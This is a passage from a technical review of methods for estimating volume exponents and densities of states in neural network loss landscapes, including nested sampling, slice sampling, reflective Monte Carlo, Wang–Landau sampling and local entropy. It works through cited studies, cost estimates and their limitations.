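When λ is a million, the estimate from the mean is a thousand times more precise than the estimate from uniform points. Any reason to replace Langevin estimates with nested sampling must therefore come from systematic errors rather than sampling error. Examples are errors caused by a chain that has not settled or a transition that temperature-based sampling skips.

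### Objections from statisticians

Chopin and Robert (2008), in *Properties of nested sampling*, proved that the error in the marginal likelihood falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of live points, and becomes normally distributed. In a Gaussian example in d dimensions, both the number of steps per live point and the variance grow in proportion to d. Holding the error in log Z at η then takes a number of live points proportional to d/η² and a number of steps proportional to d²/η². If each step takes time proportional to d, the total time is proportional to d³/η². For 31 million parameters, d³ is about 3 × 10^22.

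That compute estimate is for a given absolute error in log Z. A fixed relative error in λ needs the same N in any dimension, so by the same reasoning, the compute scales as d² for lowering the loss ceiling 100-fold and as d for a single ceiling.

Chopin and Robert's theorem requires independent points, but in practice the replacement points come from random walks that start at a surviving point. When they wrote, it was an open problem whether the estimate converges to the right answer in that case. Martino and Llorente (2026), in *Nested Sampling*, report that Salomone, South and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by recasting the method as sequential Monte Carlo, in which a weighted population of points moves through a series of distributions. Salomone, South and colleagues proved that the estimates converge with random-walk samples, and that the marginal likelihood estimate is unbiased under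 suitable assumptions. Their proof doesn't establish how long the walks must be for a given network.

One of Martino and Llorente's complaints is that the usual derivation replaces the mean shrinkage factor, N/(N + 1), with e^(−1/N) for no clear reason. The difference is usually negligible for marginal likelihoods, but over the 830 million nats of the Pythia example it would come to about 830,000 nats, hundreds of times the statistical error. For log-volumes, e^(−1/N) is correct, because −1/N is the exact mean of the shrinkage factor's logarithm. The factor N/(N + 1) gives the mean of the volume itself, which a few runs with unusually slow shrinkage dominate. Murray and colleagues simulated runs with eight live points, and the volume after i steps followed e^(−i/N). After 2,000 steps, the other formula is about six orders of magnitude higher.

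They also point out that the shrinkage statistics fail when many points have the same loss. This would be a serious problem for a count of misclassified examples, which takes only whole-number values, and for the rounded losses described above. Skilling gives every point a random label and uses it to break ties. Murray and colleagues needed the same method for the Potts model, where many states have equal likelihood.

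Martino and Llorente mainly object to the replacement step. They argue that drawing a point from the prior below a ceiling can be harder than sampling the posterior itself, and that all the theory depends on this step. Skilling had expected the two to be about equally hard, since in a d-dimensional Gaussian a random walk needs around d moves to become independent of its starting point in either case. Martino and Llorente grant that good software seems to have solved the problem in practice, but they are thinking mostly of cosmology and astronomy, where a model like Planck's has 21 parameters.

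Chopin and Robert's experiments go up to 100 dimensions. With 100 live points and one sweep through the coordinates per replacement, the bias rose sharply with the dimension d. Three sweeps kept it small for most values of d, and five did little better except perhaps at d = 100. Using 500 live points with one sweep took as much computation as 100 points with five sweeps, and gave larger errors. They recommend lengthening the walks until the errors stop changing, and only then adding live points.

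## Sampling uniformly below a loss ceiling in high dimensions

The statistics of nested sampling assume that each replacement is an independent, uniform draw from the region below the ceiling. Nobody can write that region down because, as Martino and Llorente point out, that would require inverting the loss function. Drawing from the prior until a point lands in the region is the same as random guessing and takes 1/V(ε) attempts on average. An experimenter can only test points one at a time, starting from the surviving live points.

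Some methods fit a shape around the survivors and draw new points from it. The others copy a survivor and move the copy randomly until its position no longer depends on where it started. These random moves form a Markov chain, as does the noisy gradient descent behind the Langevin estimate. Switching from Langevin dynamics to this second kind of method therefore still leaves the question of how long the chain must run.

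### Nearly every point is just below the ceiling

When λ is large, uniform points lie just below the ceiling, as noted above, and the power law gives the exact distance. The density of a point's excess loss s is λs^(λ−1)/ε^λ. Averaging s over this density gives

mean excess loss = ε · λ/(λ + 1)

The average point is therefore ε/(λ + 1) below the ceiling. With λ = 500 this gap is 0.2% of ε, and 99% of the points lie within 0.9% of the ceiling.

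The loss must be computed precisely enough to resolve gaps of this size. The table is for a ceiling of ε = 0.01 nats and a total loss just above 1, where neighbouring single-precision numbers are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart.

| λ | Average gap below the ceiling | Single-precision steps in the gap | Batch size at which sampling noise equals the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,600 | 500,000 |
| 500 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 170 | 50 million |
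| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.08 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |

Double precision solves the rounding problem for all three rows, but the last column is harder to deal with. It gives the number of examples needed if each test of a point uses a fresh random batch. Setting the variation between samples of n examples, given earlier as √(2ε/n), equal to ε/λ gives n = 2λ²/ε.

Smaller batches add scatter and also bias the sample toward losses above the ceiling. If a random walk tests each proposed move on a fresh batch, its long-run distribution weights each point by the chance that the point passes the test. With λ = 500, ε = 0.01 and batches of 100,000 examples, the noise at the ceiling is less than 5% of ε, but the long-run distribution peaks at an excess loss of about 0.024. A point there passes only about once in 10^90 tests, but there is 10^191 times as much volume at that loss as at the ceiling. A real walk would stall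 before reaching that loss, at some point above the ceiling where nearly every proposal fails.

Using the same examples for every test avoids this, but each evaluation then requires a pass over the whole set, and the measured exponent is specific to those examples. Langevin chains have an advantage because they can run on small, changing batches.

### Fitting a shape to the survivors

In a few dimensions, it is efficient to fit an ellipsoid around the live points, pick points uniformly inside it and keep the first one whose loss is below the ceiling. The draws are independent because they don't come from a chain. However, any mismatch in shape compounds over the axes. If the region is itself an ellipsoid and the fitted one is 10% too long along every axis, the fraction of draws that succeed is 1.1^(−d), which is 39% for d = 10, about one in 14,000 for d = 100 and one in 10^41 for d = 1,000.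 An ellipsoid that is too small is worse, because it leaves out part of the region and the draws don't reveal the omission.

A neural network can learn a more flexible shape. *Generative Nested Sampling of Atomistic Thermodynamic Landscapes* (Coretti, Unglert and colleagues, 2026) used a normalizing flow. This is a network that turns simple random numbers into samples from a complicated distribution and also gives the probability density of each sample. They trained one flow on the recent live points, with the energy ceiling as an extra input. Because the density is known, they could correct the flow's errors by weighting and rejecting its samples.

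The test system was disks that repel each other at short range and attract each other at longer range. The flow cut the number of energy evaluations by up to two orders of magnitude, but the running time by only about 30%. The reduction in running time should be larger when the energy takes longer to compute.

Coretti and colleagues also compared a system of eight disks, which has 16 coordinates, with a gravitational-wave problem that has 15 parameters. The gravitational-wave problem has one main peak with smooth ridges. The disk system has many separate minima, because swapping two identical disks gives a different point with the same energy, and the disks would have to collide on the straight path between those points. Flows performed worst when the disks were dense and disordered.

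Hidden units in a neural network are interchangeable in the same way, and a layer of 128 units has about 10^215 orderings. An estimate confined to a small ball around one trained network avoids most of these copies, but errors still compound over d axes.

### Random walks and slices

The simplest chain is a random walk that rejects every move that would raise the loss above the ceiling. The steps have to be short because nearly every point is close to the boundary. In a ball of radius R, a typical point's squared distance from the centre is only about 2R²/d less than R². A step of length s adds s² to that squared distance, plus or minus about 2Rs/√d depending on its direction. Steps much longer than R/√d therefore almost always leave the ball. With steps of length R/√d, a random walk needs about d steps to cover a distance of R.

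Hit-and-run slice sampling avoids having to choose a step length so carefully:

1. Pick a random direction and consider the line through the present point.
2. Place an interval of width w at random around the point, and extend it in steps of w until both ends are above the ceiling.
3. Pick a uniform point in the interval. If it is below the ceiling, move there.
4. Otherwise, shorten the interval so that it ends at the failed point, and return to step 3.

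Yallup, Kroupa and Handley (2026) calculated in *Nested Slice Sampling* that the width w requiring the least computation is about 1.36 times the length of the line segment inside the region. A width that is too large adds little work, since each failed point shortens the interval and the extra work grows only logarithmically with w, whereas one that is too small adds more because the number of extensions grows as 1/w.

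In tests on a Gaussian with a hundredfold spread of curvatures, each slice step took about five loss evaluations, with a standard deviation of 1.2, at dimensions d = 10, 50 and 100. A random walk took 20 to 25 evaluations per accepted move, with a standard deviation above 30. This variation matters on a graphics processor (GPU), where many chains run in lockstep, so each step takes as long as the slowest chain.

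Slice steps are short too. In a d-dimensional ball of radius R, the line segment that each step samples from has an average length of about 3.2R/√d, so a chain of slice steps also needs a number of steps proportional to d. Slice sampling is faster than the random walk by a constant factor and is easier to tune.

### Nested Slice Sampling

Yallup and colleagues built these steps into a version of nested sampling for GPUs. By default, it keeps 1,000 live points and discards the worst 100 at once. It then copies 100 randomly chosen survivors, moves each copy by d slice steps, and adds them to the live points. The volume estimate treats the batch as 100 successive removals from a shrinking set, so the counting rule still applies. On a 25-parameter problem, increasing the batch size reduced the running time almost proportionally, and accuracy held until a batch exceeded half the live points.

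The program also adapts the slice directions to the shape of the region. It computes the covariance matrix of the live points and draws directions that favour the longer axes. This resembles the preconditioning used for random rays, but here a poor choice only slows the chain.

The comparison was with tempered sequential Monte Carlo, in which the temperature falls from one distribution to the next. The table gives log marginal likelihoods over five runs. In the last two columns, the moves between temperatures use either random walks or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows long trajectories guided by the gradient.

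| Problem | d | Nested Slice Sampling | Tempered, random walk | Tempered, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Gaussian peaks (true value −46.05) | 10 | −45.97 ± 0.11 | −47.93 ± 1.33 | −46.13 ± 0.46 |
| Credit-risk regression | 25 | −529.12 ± 0.26 | −529.53 ± 0.18 | −529.19 ± 0.08 |
| Radon levels in Indiana homes | 97 | −2591.13 ± 2.43 | −3033.96 ± 376.35 | −2596.62 ± 8.59 |
| Stock-market volatility | 103 | −571.25 ± 0.18 | −572.87 ± 0.62 | −571.02 ± 0.19 |

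When Yallup and colleagues raised the Gaussian-peaks problem to 20 dimensions, Nested Slice Sampling had an average error of 0.35, compared with about 8 for both tempered methods, which often missed peaks. On the volatility problem, which is smooth, the Hamiltonian version gave the best samples and used about a seventh as many loss evaluations.

The loss ceiling explains only part of the good results. In the ten-dimensional test, tempered sampling with slice moves gave −46.07 ± 0.05, and its samples matched the true distribution better than those from Nested Slice Sampling. Slice moves seem to have mattered more there than the choice between a ceiling and a temperature.

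The runs on the two largest problems used 3d slice steps per replacement instead of d, which Yallup and colleagues think was probably more than necessary. They consider the method's practical limits an open problem, and expect that more sophisticated moves, such as gradient-guided ones, may be necessary above about 1,000 dimensions.

### Reflecting off the boundary

For a neural network, computing a gradient takes only a few times as much compute as evaluating the loss, so a sampler can use gradients to make longer moves. Galilean Monte Carlo moves a point in a straight line at constant speed. If a step lands above the loss ceiling, the algorithm uses the gradient at that outside point to estimate the boundary's orientation and reflects the velocity off it. If the reflected step also lands outside, the point stays where it was and its velocity reverses.

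Such methods had underestimated marginal likelihoods, with an error that grew with dimension, and in practice did not seem to work beyond some tens of dimensions. Kroupa, Csányi and Handley (2025), in *Resonances in reflective Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, looked for the cause in the two simplest regions, a ball and a cube. They released many particles from one point with random velocities and tracked how far the particles' distribution was from uniform over time.

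The cloud of particles spread out and then gathered again. In high dimensions, particles with random Gaussian velocities all move at nearly the same speed, so they travel outwards as a thin shell. In a ball of 100 dimensions, the shell reassembled near the point opposite the start. Reflecting particles from a point outside the wall, instead of exactly at it, causes a second kind of bunching. Faster particles that were ahead of slower ones are still nearer the wall after they turn round, so they catch up and the group contracts.

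In the cube, larger steps left some particles bouncing along a single line and others stuck where they started. The step size at which this happened fell roughly as 1/d. For the ball, the relevant step size fell as 1/√d. Adding a little noise to the velocity at each step damped the oscillations, but in the cube, too much noise slowed mixing.

These chains converge to the uniform distribution if they run long enough with freshly drawn velocities. But nested sampling runs many short chains and keeps one point from each, so long-run convergence is little help.

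Yallup and colleagues compared three reflecting methods with slice sampling in up to 300 dimensions, on a family of losses with known marginal likelihoods. Galilean Monte Carlo became inaccurate above 30 dimensions, a later variant had smaller errors, and another method failed in four dimensions. Slice sampling stayed accurate throughout. But the test used 25d changes of direction per replacement, so it does not show that d slice steps are enough in 300 dimensions.

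They attribute the low marginal likelihoods to an excess of points close to the boundary. The same excess would make λ̂ too high, because it lowers the average of log(ε/ℓ), and the exponent formula for uniform points divides by that average.

### A million dimensions, if the loss is convex

Cai, McEwen and Pereyra (2021), in *Proximal nested sampling for high-dimensional Bayesian model selection*, designed a method for images, where every pixel is a parameter. It can handle around a million dimensions and more, and they validated it on large Gaussian models with known answers. Each move is

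x′ = x − (δ/2)·∇f(x) − (δ/2γ)·(x − x₀) + √δ · noise

Here f is the negative log of the prior density, δ is the step size, x₀ is the point nearest to x in the region below the ceiling, and γ sets how strongly the third term pulls x back toward that region. The third term vanishes when x is inside the region, because then x₀ = x. A final accept-or-reject test corrects the errors of the finite step and rejects any proposal above the ceiling. The largest-scale version of nested sampling is therefore also a Langevin chain, but it uses a hard loss ceiling instead of a temperature.

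The method requires both f and the negative log-likelihood to be convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Every region below a ceiling is then a single convex body, which makes the nearest point x₀ unique and fairly easy to find. Cai and colleagues say that the method has no way to handle several separate peaks.

Even the smallest neural networks fail this condition, including the earlier example with loss (xy − 1)². The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, but the loss at their midpoint is 0.32. A low ceiling therefore leaves a curved, non-convex region, and finding the nearest point in such a region is itself a hard optimisation problem.

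The million-dimensional result is also weak evidence of how hard it is to estimate an unknown λ. In the main imaging example, the loss is the squared error of a linear measurement. The exponent at its minimum is half the rank of the measurement matrix, which can be computed with linear algebra, without sampling.

### How long the chain must run

The rule of d slice steps assumes a roughly round region. Yallup and colleagues show that the average slice length in an ellipsoid depends on the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths, the same average that makes radial estimates too small. Unlike a set of random rays, a slice chain can reach the ends of the long axes by taking more steps.

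The number of steps follows from a rough calculation. Let the loss be quadratic with curvatures h₁, …, h_d. One slice step changes each coordinate by about R/d, where R² = 2ε/mean(h). The region's spread along axis i is about √(2ε/hᵢ)/√d. A random walk needs the square of the ratio of those two lengths, so

steps to explore axis i ≈ d · mean(h)/hᵢ

An axis with a thousandth of the average curvature needs about 1,000d steps. Curvatures in language models span many orders of magnitude, so d steps would be far too few without rescaling the axes.

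The covariance of the live points provides that rescaling only when there are enough points. A thousand points determine at most 999 directions, and for Pythia 31M the full matrix would have about 10^15 entries. Yallup and colleagues suggest using only the diagonal in very high dimensions. For a network, a natural choice would be Adam's running averages of squared gradients, which improved the radial estimates. However, they can't correct for long directions that run at an angle to the weight axes.

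A chain that starts at the trained network and stops too early spreads fully along the steep axes but hardly at all along the gentler ones. The gentler axes then contribute almost nothing to the variation in loss, so λ̂ comes out too low. In a full nested sampling run, short chains leave many live points as near-copies of one another, so the effective number of live points is less than N.

Repeated runs give a partial check. If their results scatter by more than the shrinkage statistics predict, the chains are too short. Yallup and colleagues use this test, but it cannot detect a bias that every run shares. Longer chains also do not help when the ceiling has cut the region into separate pieces.

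### The cost for a small network

A network with d = 1,000 parameters has λ = 500 at a regular minimum, so lowering the loss threshold tenfold reduces log V by 500 × ln 10 = 1,151 nats. With N = 1,000 live points, this takes about 1.15 million replacements. Each replacement takes d slice steps, which makes 1.15 billion steps in total. At five loss evaluations per step, the run needs 5.8 billion evaluations.

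This is feasible for a network this small. If each evaluation runs the network on 10,000 examples, using two arithmetic operations per parameter for each example, the whole descent takes about 10^17 operations. A GPU sustaining ten trillion operations a second would finish in just over three hours.

When λ is proportional to d, the total computation grows as d³, because the number of replacements, the steps per replacement and the computation per evaluation each grow in proportion to d. The earlier estimate of d² assumed that each replacement takes only d operations. With a million parameters, the same descent would take over 300,000 years.

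Sampling below a single ceiling is far faster. Drawing 500 points that are d slice steps apart takes about five seconds for the small network and about two months for the network with a million parameters. These points still give λ to within 4.5% if d steps are enough to make them independent. If the axes along which the loss rises more gently need a thousand times as many steps, sampling the larger network would take about 160 years.

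Cosmology gives an idea of running times in practice. In *High-Dimensional Bayesian Model Comparison in Cosmology with GPU-Accelerated Nested Sampling* (2025), Lovick, Yallup and colleagues used Nested Slice Sampling to compare two models of dark energy, the larger with 39 parameters. The comparison took two days on one GPU, against an estimated eight months for older software on ordinary processors. Each likelihood took a lot of computation, and many could not run efficiently at once. On a six-parameter problem without that bottleneck, the GPU version finished in 12 seconds. The researchers think much larger problems, such as reconstructing an entire map of the matter in the universe, are infeasible without gradients.

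### Nested sampling of neural networks

*Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (Javid, Handley and colleagues, 2020) applied nested sampling to real but tiny networks. The task was to predict Boston house prices from 13 features, with 253 records for training and 253 for testing. The models ranged from linear regression with 14 parameters to networks with up to four hidden layers and 156 parameters. The researchers used 1,000 live points and 5d slice-sampling repeats per replacement, and checked that the results remained stable when they changed the number of repeats. The longest runs took up to 12 hours on ordinary processors.

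Models with a higher marginal likelihood generally predicted the test records better across 49 combinations of architecture, activation function and prior, each averaged over ten splits of the data. ReLU networks had higher marginal likelihoods and better test predictions than equivalent networks with tanh, a smooth activation. The distributions over weights had several peaks and were far from Gaussian, even in networks this small. For some of the models, Javid and colleagues forced the weights into a fixed order, which removes the duplicate peaks that come from swapping hidden units.

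These runs were meant to compute marginal likelihoods, but their output also contains the local slope from the prior down to the best fits. The smallest network that Scherlis and Belrose measured has 4,810 parameters. By the d³ rule, a run that takes 12 hours at 156 parameters would take about 40 years at that size on the same hardware, even with the same small dataset.

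## Density-of-states and local-entropy estimates for neural networks

Nested sampling works its way down from high loss to low loss. Physicists also use random walks that move freely up and down, and they measure how much parameter space there is at each value of the loss. This amount is the density of states, g. The name comes from physics, where it counts the arrangements of a system at each energy. Adding up g over every excess loss below the threshold gives the near-optimal volume:

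V(ε) = ∫₀^ε g(s) ds

So g is the derivative of V, and the local slope at any threshold is

λ(ε) = ε · g(ε) / V(ε)

For a pure power law, g is proportional to ε^(λ−1), so log g plotted against log ε has slope λ−1. Most methods find g only up to a constant factor, which doesn't change this slope.

The people who have measured g in neural networks mostly wanted to explain generalisation, and their papers report no exponents.

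### The Wang–Landau algorithm

A random walk that accepts every move spends nearly all its time at the most common loss values. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) considers a single-layer network with 100 weights, each either +1 or −1. The network has about 1.3 × 10^30 possible settings, and visiting all of them at one per nanosecond would take more than 10^13 years.

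If g were known, the walk could favour each setting in proportion to 1/g. A loss with a million times fewer settings would then get as much time as any other. The physicists Wang and Landau found in 2001 that a walk can build up the estimate of g as it goes:

1. Set log g to zero at every level of the loss, set the increment log f to 1, and start an empty count of visits to each level.
2. Propose a small change, such as flipping a few weights, and compute the new loss.
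3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if that ratio is above one.
4. At the level where the walk now stands, add log f to log g and add one to the count.
5. When the counts are roughly equal (typically when the lowest is at least 80% of the average), halve log f and clear the counts.
6. Stop when log f is tiny.

Step 4 makes the walk slightly less likely to return to each level it visits, which pushes it towards levels it has visited less often. The large early increments give a rough estimate of g, and the small later ones refine it. If the network has d binary weights and the walk covers every loss, the normalizing constant of g is also determined, because the densities must sum to 2^d.

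A single walk can take a very long time to cross a wide range of losses. Replica exchange splits the range into overlapping windows with one walker in each. Neighbouring walkers sometimes swap parameter settings when both lie in the overlap, and an acceptance rule keeps each walk's long-run distribution correct. At the end, the experimenter adds a constant to each window's estimate of log g so that the estimates agree where the windows overlap.

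### Binary networks across the whole range of losses

Mele and colleagues ran the algorithm on networks with binary weights and at most one hidden layer. Their loss was the fraction of training examples that the network misclassified. For a two-class task, flipping the sign of every weight in a single-layer network reverses every prediction, so g is symmetric around a loss of one half. It was a bell curve for random inputs, but fell almost linearly on either side of the centre for handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST.

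Changing the data changed the shape of g. For two well-separated clouds of points on opposite sides of the origin, g peaked at the two ends, so most weight settings classified either every point correctly or every point incorrectly. Mislabelling some of the points moved the peaks back towards the middle. The share of parameter space that fits the training data can therefore range from large to vanishingly small, depending on the data.

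This density covers only the training loss, so we can't use it to tell which of the parameter settings that fit the training data would also do well on new data.

### Do most fits generalise?

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022, based on experiments in which networks generalised without gradient descent. According to Pakman and colleagues, Peleg and Hein argued in 2024 that proper initialisation and a normalised loss explain those results away. In Peleg and Hein's guess-and-check experiments, networks that fitted the training data by chance did worse on new data than networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at each step.

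The main evidence on the other side comes from *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It estimates entropy, the logarithm of the density of states, as a function of both training loss and test performance on four machine learning tasks, for networks with up to about a million parameters. It uses a variant of Wang–Landau sampling for continuous weights, which simulates the weights' motion as if they were the coordinates of molecules, with added noise acting as heat. The 2026 journal version reports that, at low training loss, the high-entropy networks generally did better on new data than networks found by SGD and other standard methods.

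Guessing could handle only 32 examples, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues had used far more, so Pakman and colleagues measured what happens at dataset sizes in between.

They trained three image classifiers, with 75,958 to 151,862 binary weights, on 30, 300 or 600 images divided equally among ten classes. The images came from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They estimated the joint density g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. To keep the problem manageable, they covered only settings with at most five training errors and with test accuracies in a band ten percentage points wide, chosen to include the peak.

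Each proposed move flipped between three and nine weights and required a pass over the training images and all 10,000 test images. Four or six walkers ran in parallel, each on its own GPU, at about 1.5 million steps an hour. With 300 or 600 training images, the runs took between 274 and 645 hours.

They did not need to draw random fits, because among settings with no training errors, the density falls so steeply on both sides of its peak that a random fit would almost certainly land close to it. They compared the test accuracy at the peak with that of networks trained by a version of gradient descent adapted to binary weights. The table shows the advantage of full-batch gradient descent in percentage points.

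| Network | Weights | MNIST, 30 images | 300 | 600 | Fashion-MNIST, 30 images | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 75,958 | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Deeper | 76,282 | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Wider | 151,862 | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

For the base network on MNIST, a random fit would classify 28.5% of test images correctly after 30 training images and 75.0% after 600. Gradient descent got 58.7% and 88.5%. Guessing would give 10%, so typical fits generalise a good deal even without the optimiser. Gradient descent improves accuracy further, especially when data is scarce.

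The gap does not decline steadily. For the deeper network on MNIST, it rises between 300 and 600 images. The gap against SGD rises over the same interval in three of the six combinations of network and dataset, by about a point or less. These small rises may be noise, since the accuracies of the trained networks often vary by several points between runs. Most of the clear decline happens between 30 and 300 images.

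How the gap changes with more data also depends on the measure. A difference in percentage points tends to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. In terms of error rates, a random fit of the base network on MNIST makes 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rises for all three networks on MNIST and falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. By that measure, only the Fashion-MNIST results support the claim that gradient descent matters less as data grows.

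Pakman and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible, but their experiments don't reach the point where the two groups' results would agree. At 600 images gradient descent still beats random fits by at least five points, whereas Yang, Zhang and colleagues found random fits about as good as trained networks or better. Besides the amount of data, the experiments also differ in the type of weights, since one group used binary weights and the other continuous ones.

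The effect of width is also unresolved. Peleg and Hein found that wider networks did better with SGD but not with guessing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues saw a larger advantage for high-entropy states in narrower networks, and in one of their tasks the advantage vanished once the network was wide enough. These results are consistent with the proof for matrix factorisation in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, where width also counts against the hypothesis. But in the binary networks, doubling the width of the hidden layer made random fits up to 2.4 points more accurate in five of six cases and left the sixth practically unchanged.

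Later work has applied the molecular method to grokking. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares a network that has memorised its training data to a liquid that cools too fast and freezes into a disordered glass. On this account, gradient-based training lowers the loss so quickly that it traps the network in a minimum that doesn't generalise. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) tested networks that had learned modular arithmetic. After memorising noisy data, high-entropy networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, dropped to about 75%. So the largest part of the low-loss region may differ from the part that training finds, even when networks in both parts give the right answers.

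### Simplicity bias

One objection is that volume explains nothing, even if the measured densities are correct. Many weight settings compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have vastly more settings than complicated ones. Pakman and colleagues review evidence that a function's share of parameter space falls roughly exponentially with its complexity. If the true pattern in the data is simple, the functions that match it will occupy a large volume because they are simple too.

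Guess-and-check draws random weights until the network fits all n training examples. If a random guess computes the target function with probability p, the search effectively chooses from a list of about 1/p functions. By standard results for finite lists, a function from the list that fits the examples will usually have an error rate of at most about log(1/p)/n, a bound that doesn't include the number of weights. With p = e^(−50) and 1,000 examples, the bound is about 5%.

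Pakman and colleagues conclude that the volume hypothesis is better seen as a consequence of simplicity bias. They add that the training set alone does not determine whether a network generalises well, because that also depends on the new data the network is tested on. With the same architecture and training images, the volume of good solutions could be large for one target and tiny for another. This objection does not affect the comparison with gradient descent, because one can still ask whether training does better than the typical fit, whatever makes the typical fit accurate.

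The hypothesis in this form concerns the share of all fits that do well on new data, whereas the radial estimates described earlier measure the volume around one trained network. A learning coefficient describes how that volume shrinks, so it doesn't confirm or refute the hypothesis.

### Local entropy

Local entropy connects the two kinds of volume by measuring how many good settings lie at a given distance from a particular solution. Physicists first calculated it for the binary perceptron, a single-layer network with weights of ±1. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reviews their finding that some solutions lie in rare, very dense clusters and generalise significantly better than typical solutions. Practical algorithms can find these clusters even though they contain only a minority of solutions. In this model, an algorithm can therefore generalise better than a randomly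 chosen solution by finding an unusual region, much as gradient descent did on small datasets.

This led to training methods designed to find such regions. *Entropy-SGD* (Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues, 2016) replaced the usual loss with one based on local entropy and used a short Langevin chain to compute its gradient before each update. *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) found local entropy to be a good predictor of generalisation in both shallow and deep networks. Training this way requires only the gradient of the local entropy, which is easier to compute than the entropy itself.

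Bae and Jeong measured it in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*. Their version is

φ(r) = (1/d) · log ( average of e^(−τL) over all directions )

where the average covers networks at distance r√d from the trained one, so r is the typical change in each weight. The inverse temperature τ was 100, and L included a small penalty on large weights. Low-loss networks count for more in the average, but there is no sharp threshold.

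They estimated the average by sequential Monte Carlo:

1. Draw 512 directions from a distribution that favours smaller weights. This accounts for the penalty exactly and leaves only the prediction loss to sample.
2. Turn on the prediction loss a little, reweight the directions accordingly, and record the average weighting factor. Choose the size of the increase so that no few directions dominate.
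3. If the weights have become too uneven overall, copy the heavy directions and drop the light ones.
4. Move every direction by a short random walk that respects the present weighting.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss has its full effect, then multiply the recorded averages together.

They ran two independent sets of 512 directions at each distance and combined the results.

One test of the method used perceptrons with 40 to 320 continuous weights, for which a calculation from statistical physics predicts the local entropy of an infinitely large network. The estimates approached the prediction as the number of weights grew, and estimates from two independent halves of the sample differed by only about 0.0002 nats per weight. This precision is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy. The plotted curves include the growth of the sphere's area with distance, which has an exact formula and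 adds about 2.7 nats per weight over the range. The part that needs sampling is only around 0.1 nats per weight when there is one training example for every ten weights.

The main experiments used networks with about 2,500 parameters and 512 training examples in two classes. Bae and Jeong varied how thoroughly the two labels were mixed among neighbouring examples. The low-loss volume shrank more sharply close to the trained network when the labels were more mixed. Further out, the volume shrank slowly and at nearly the same rate for every dataset. By r = 1, average training accuracy had dropped to about 60% for the most mixed labels and 93% for the least mixed.

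The same pattern appeared on MNIST with randomly flipped labels, and a milder version appeared across different pairs of digits. At r = 1, networks still classified 97.9% of the training images correctly for zeros and ones, which are easy to tell apart, compared with 89.3% for fours and nines.

Curvature at the trained network can't explain this. If the loss were quadratic, its rate of increase along any direction, divided by r, would be constant. The average would shift towards flatter directions as r grew, so the rate at which φ falls, divided by r, could only stay level or decrease. In the experiments, this ratio first increased and then decreased. The loss therefore rises faster than a quadratic over part of the range. The Hessian wouldn't predict the slope of a volume measured at thresholds that reach this far.

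### From densities to an exponent

The binary-weight studies can't estimate λ because V(ε) stops changing once ε is smaller than the gap between the lowest loss and the next one, as it does when weights are rounded to a grid. For example, suppose a network has 100 binary weights and its loss is the fraction of weights that differ from a target. Raising the threshold from just above 0.01 to just above 0.1 increases the number of settings from 101 to 1.9 × 10^13, an average log-log slope of 11.3. Below 0.01, only the target is left and the slope is zero.

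Using the error rate as the loss causes the same problem even when the weights are continuous. With 600 training images, no network has an error rate between zero and 1/600. The networks with no errors usually fill a region of positive volume, so V is constant for thresholds below 1/600 and the exponent is zero.

Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, came closer by measuring the density of states for a nine-parameter network with continuous weights. The network computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Random draws were enough in nine dimensions, and Wang–Landau sampling confirmed the result. The density had peaks near losses of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which correspond to zero to four wrong answers on the four possible inputs.

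The peak at zero suggests a low slope, although the paper doesn't point this out. If the lowest bin, from 0 to b, holds more volume than the next, from b to 2b, then V(2b) is less than twice V(b), and the slope between those thresholds is below 1. By comparison, a regular minimum with nine parameters would have a slope of λ = 4.5.

This low slope may not be close to λ, its limit as ε approaches 0. The network's outputs approach 0 and 1 only as its weights grow without bound, so the minimum within any box lies at the edge. For example, suppose the loss is e^(−w) for a single weight w between 0 and 10. The slope at ε = 0.01 is about 0.18, but λ is 1 because the loss is nearly linear near the edge. The choice of box determines the value of ε at which the slope rises toward λ.

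Yang, Zhang and colleagues used continuous weights and much larger networks, but they plotted entropy against the logarithm of the total training loss. Estimating λ requires subtracting the minimum loss from the total before taking the logarithm. If the minimum is 0.01 and V follows a power law in the excess loss, the slope measured against total loss is 2λ at a loss of 0.02 and grows without limit as the loss approaches the minimum.

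Local entropy has a different problem, because it varies the distance from the trained network but keeps τ fixed. One could adapt it by summing the shells inside a ball to get Z(τ), repeating this at several values of τ, and measuring the slope of log Z against log τ, which is λ for a power law. The method looks precise enough for this. If λ = 500 and τ changes tenfold, estimating λ to within 10% allows an error of 115 nats in the change in log Z, or about 0.05 nats per weight in a network of this size.

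τ = 100 is far too low. A power law with λ = 500 would then have an average excess loss of λ/τ = 5 nats, whereas a network that always gives both classes equal probability has a loss of only 0.69 nats. Reaching 0.01 nats would take τ = 50,000, where the good directions are much rarer and the sampler needs more stages. The penalty on large weights would also have to move from the loss into the measure, because in the loss it adds slight curvature in every direction, which will usually make the limiting exponent d/2. The trained network would also have to be at a minimum, but Bae and Jeong stopped training as soon as a network classified every training example correctly.

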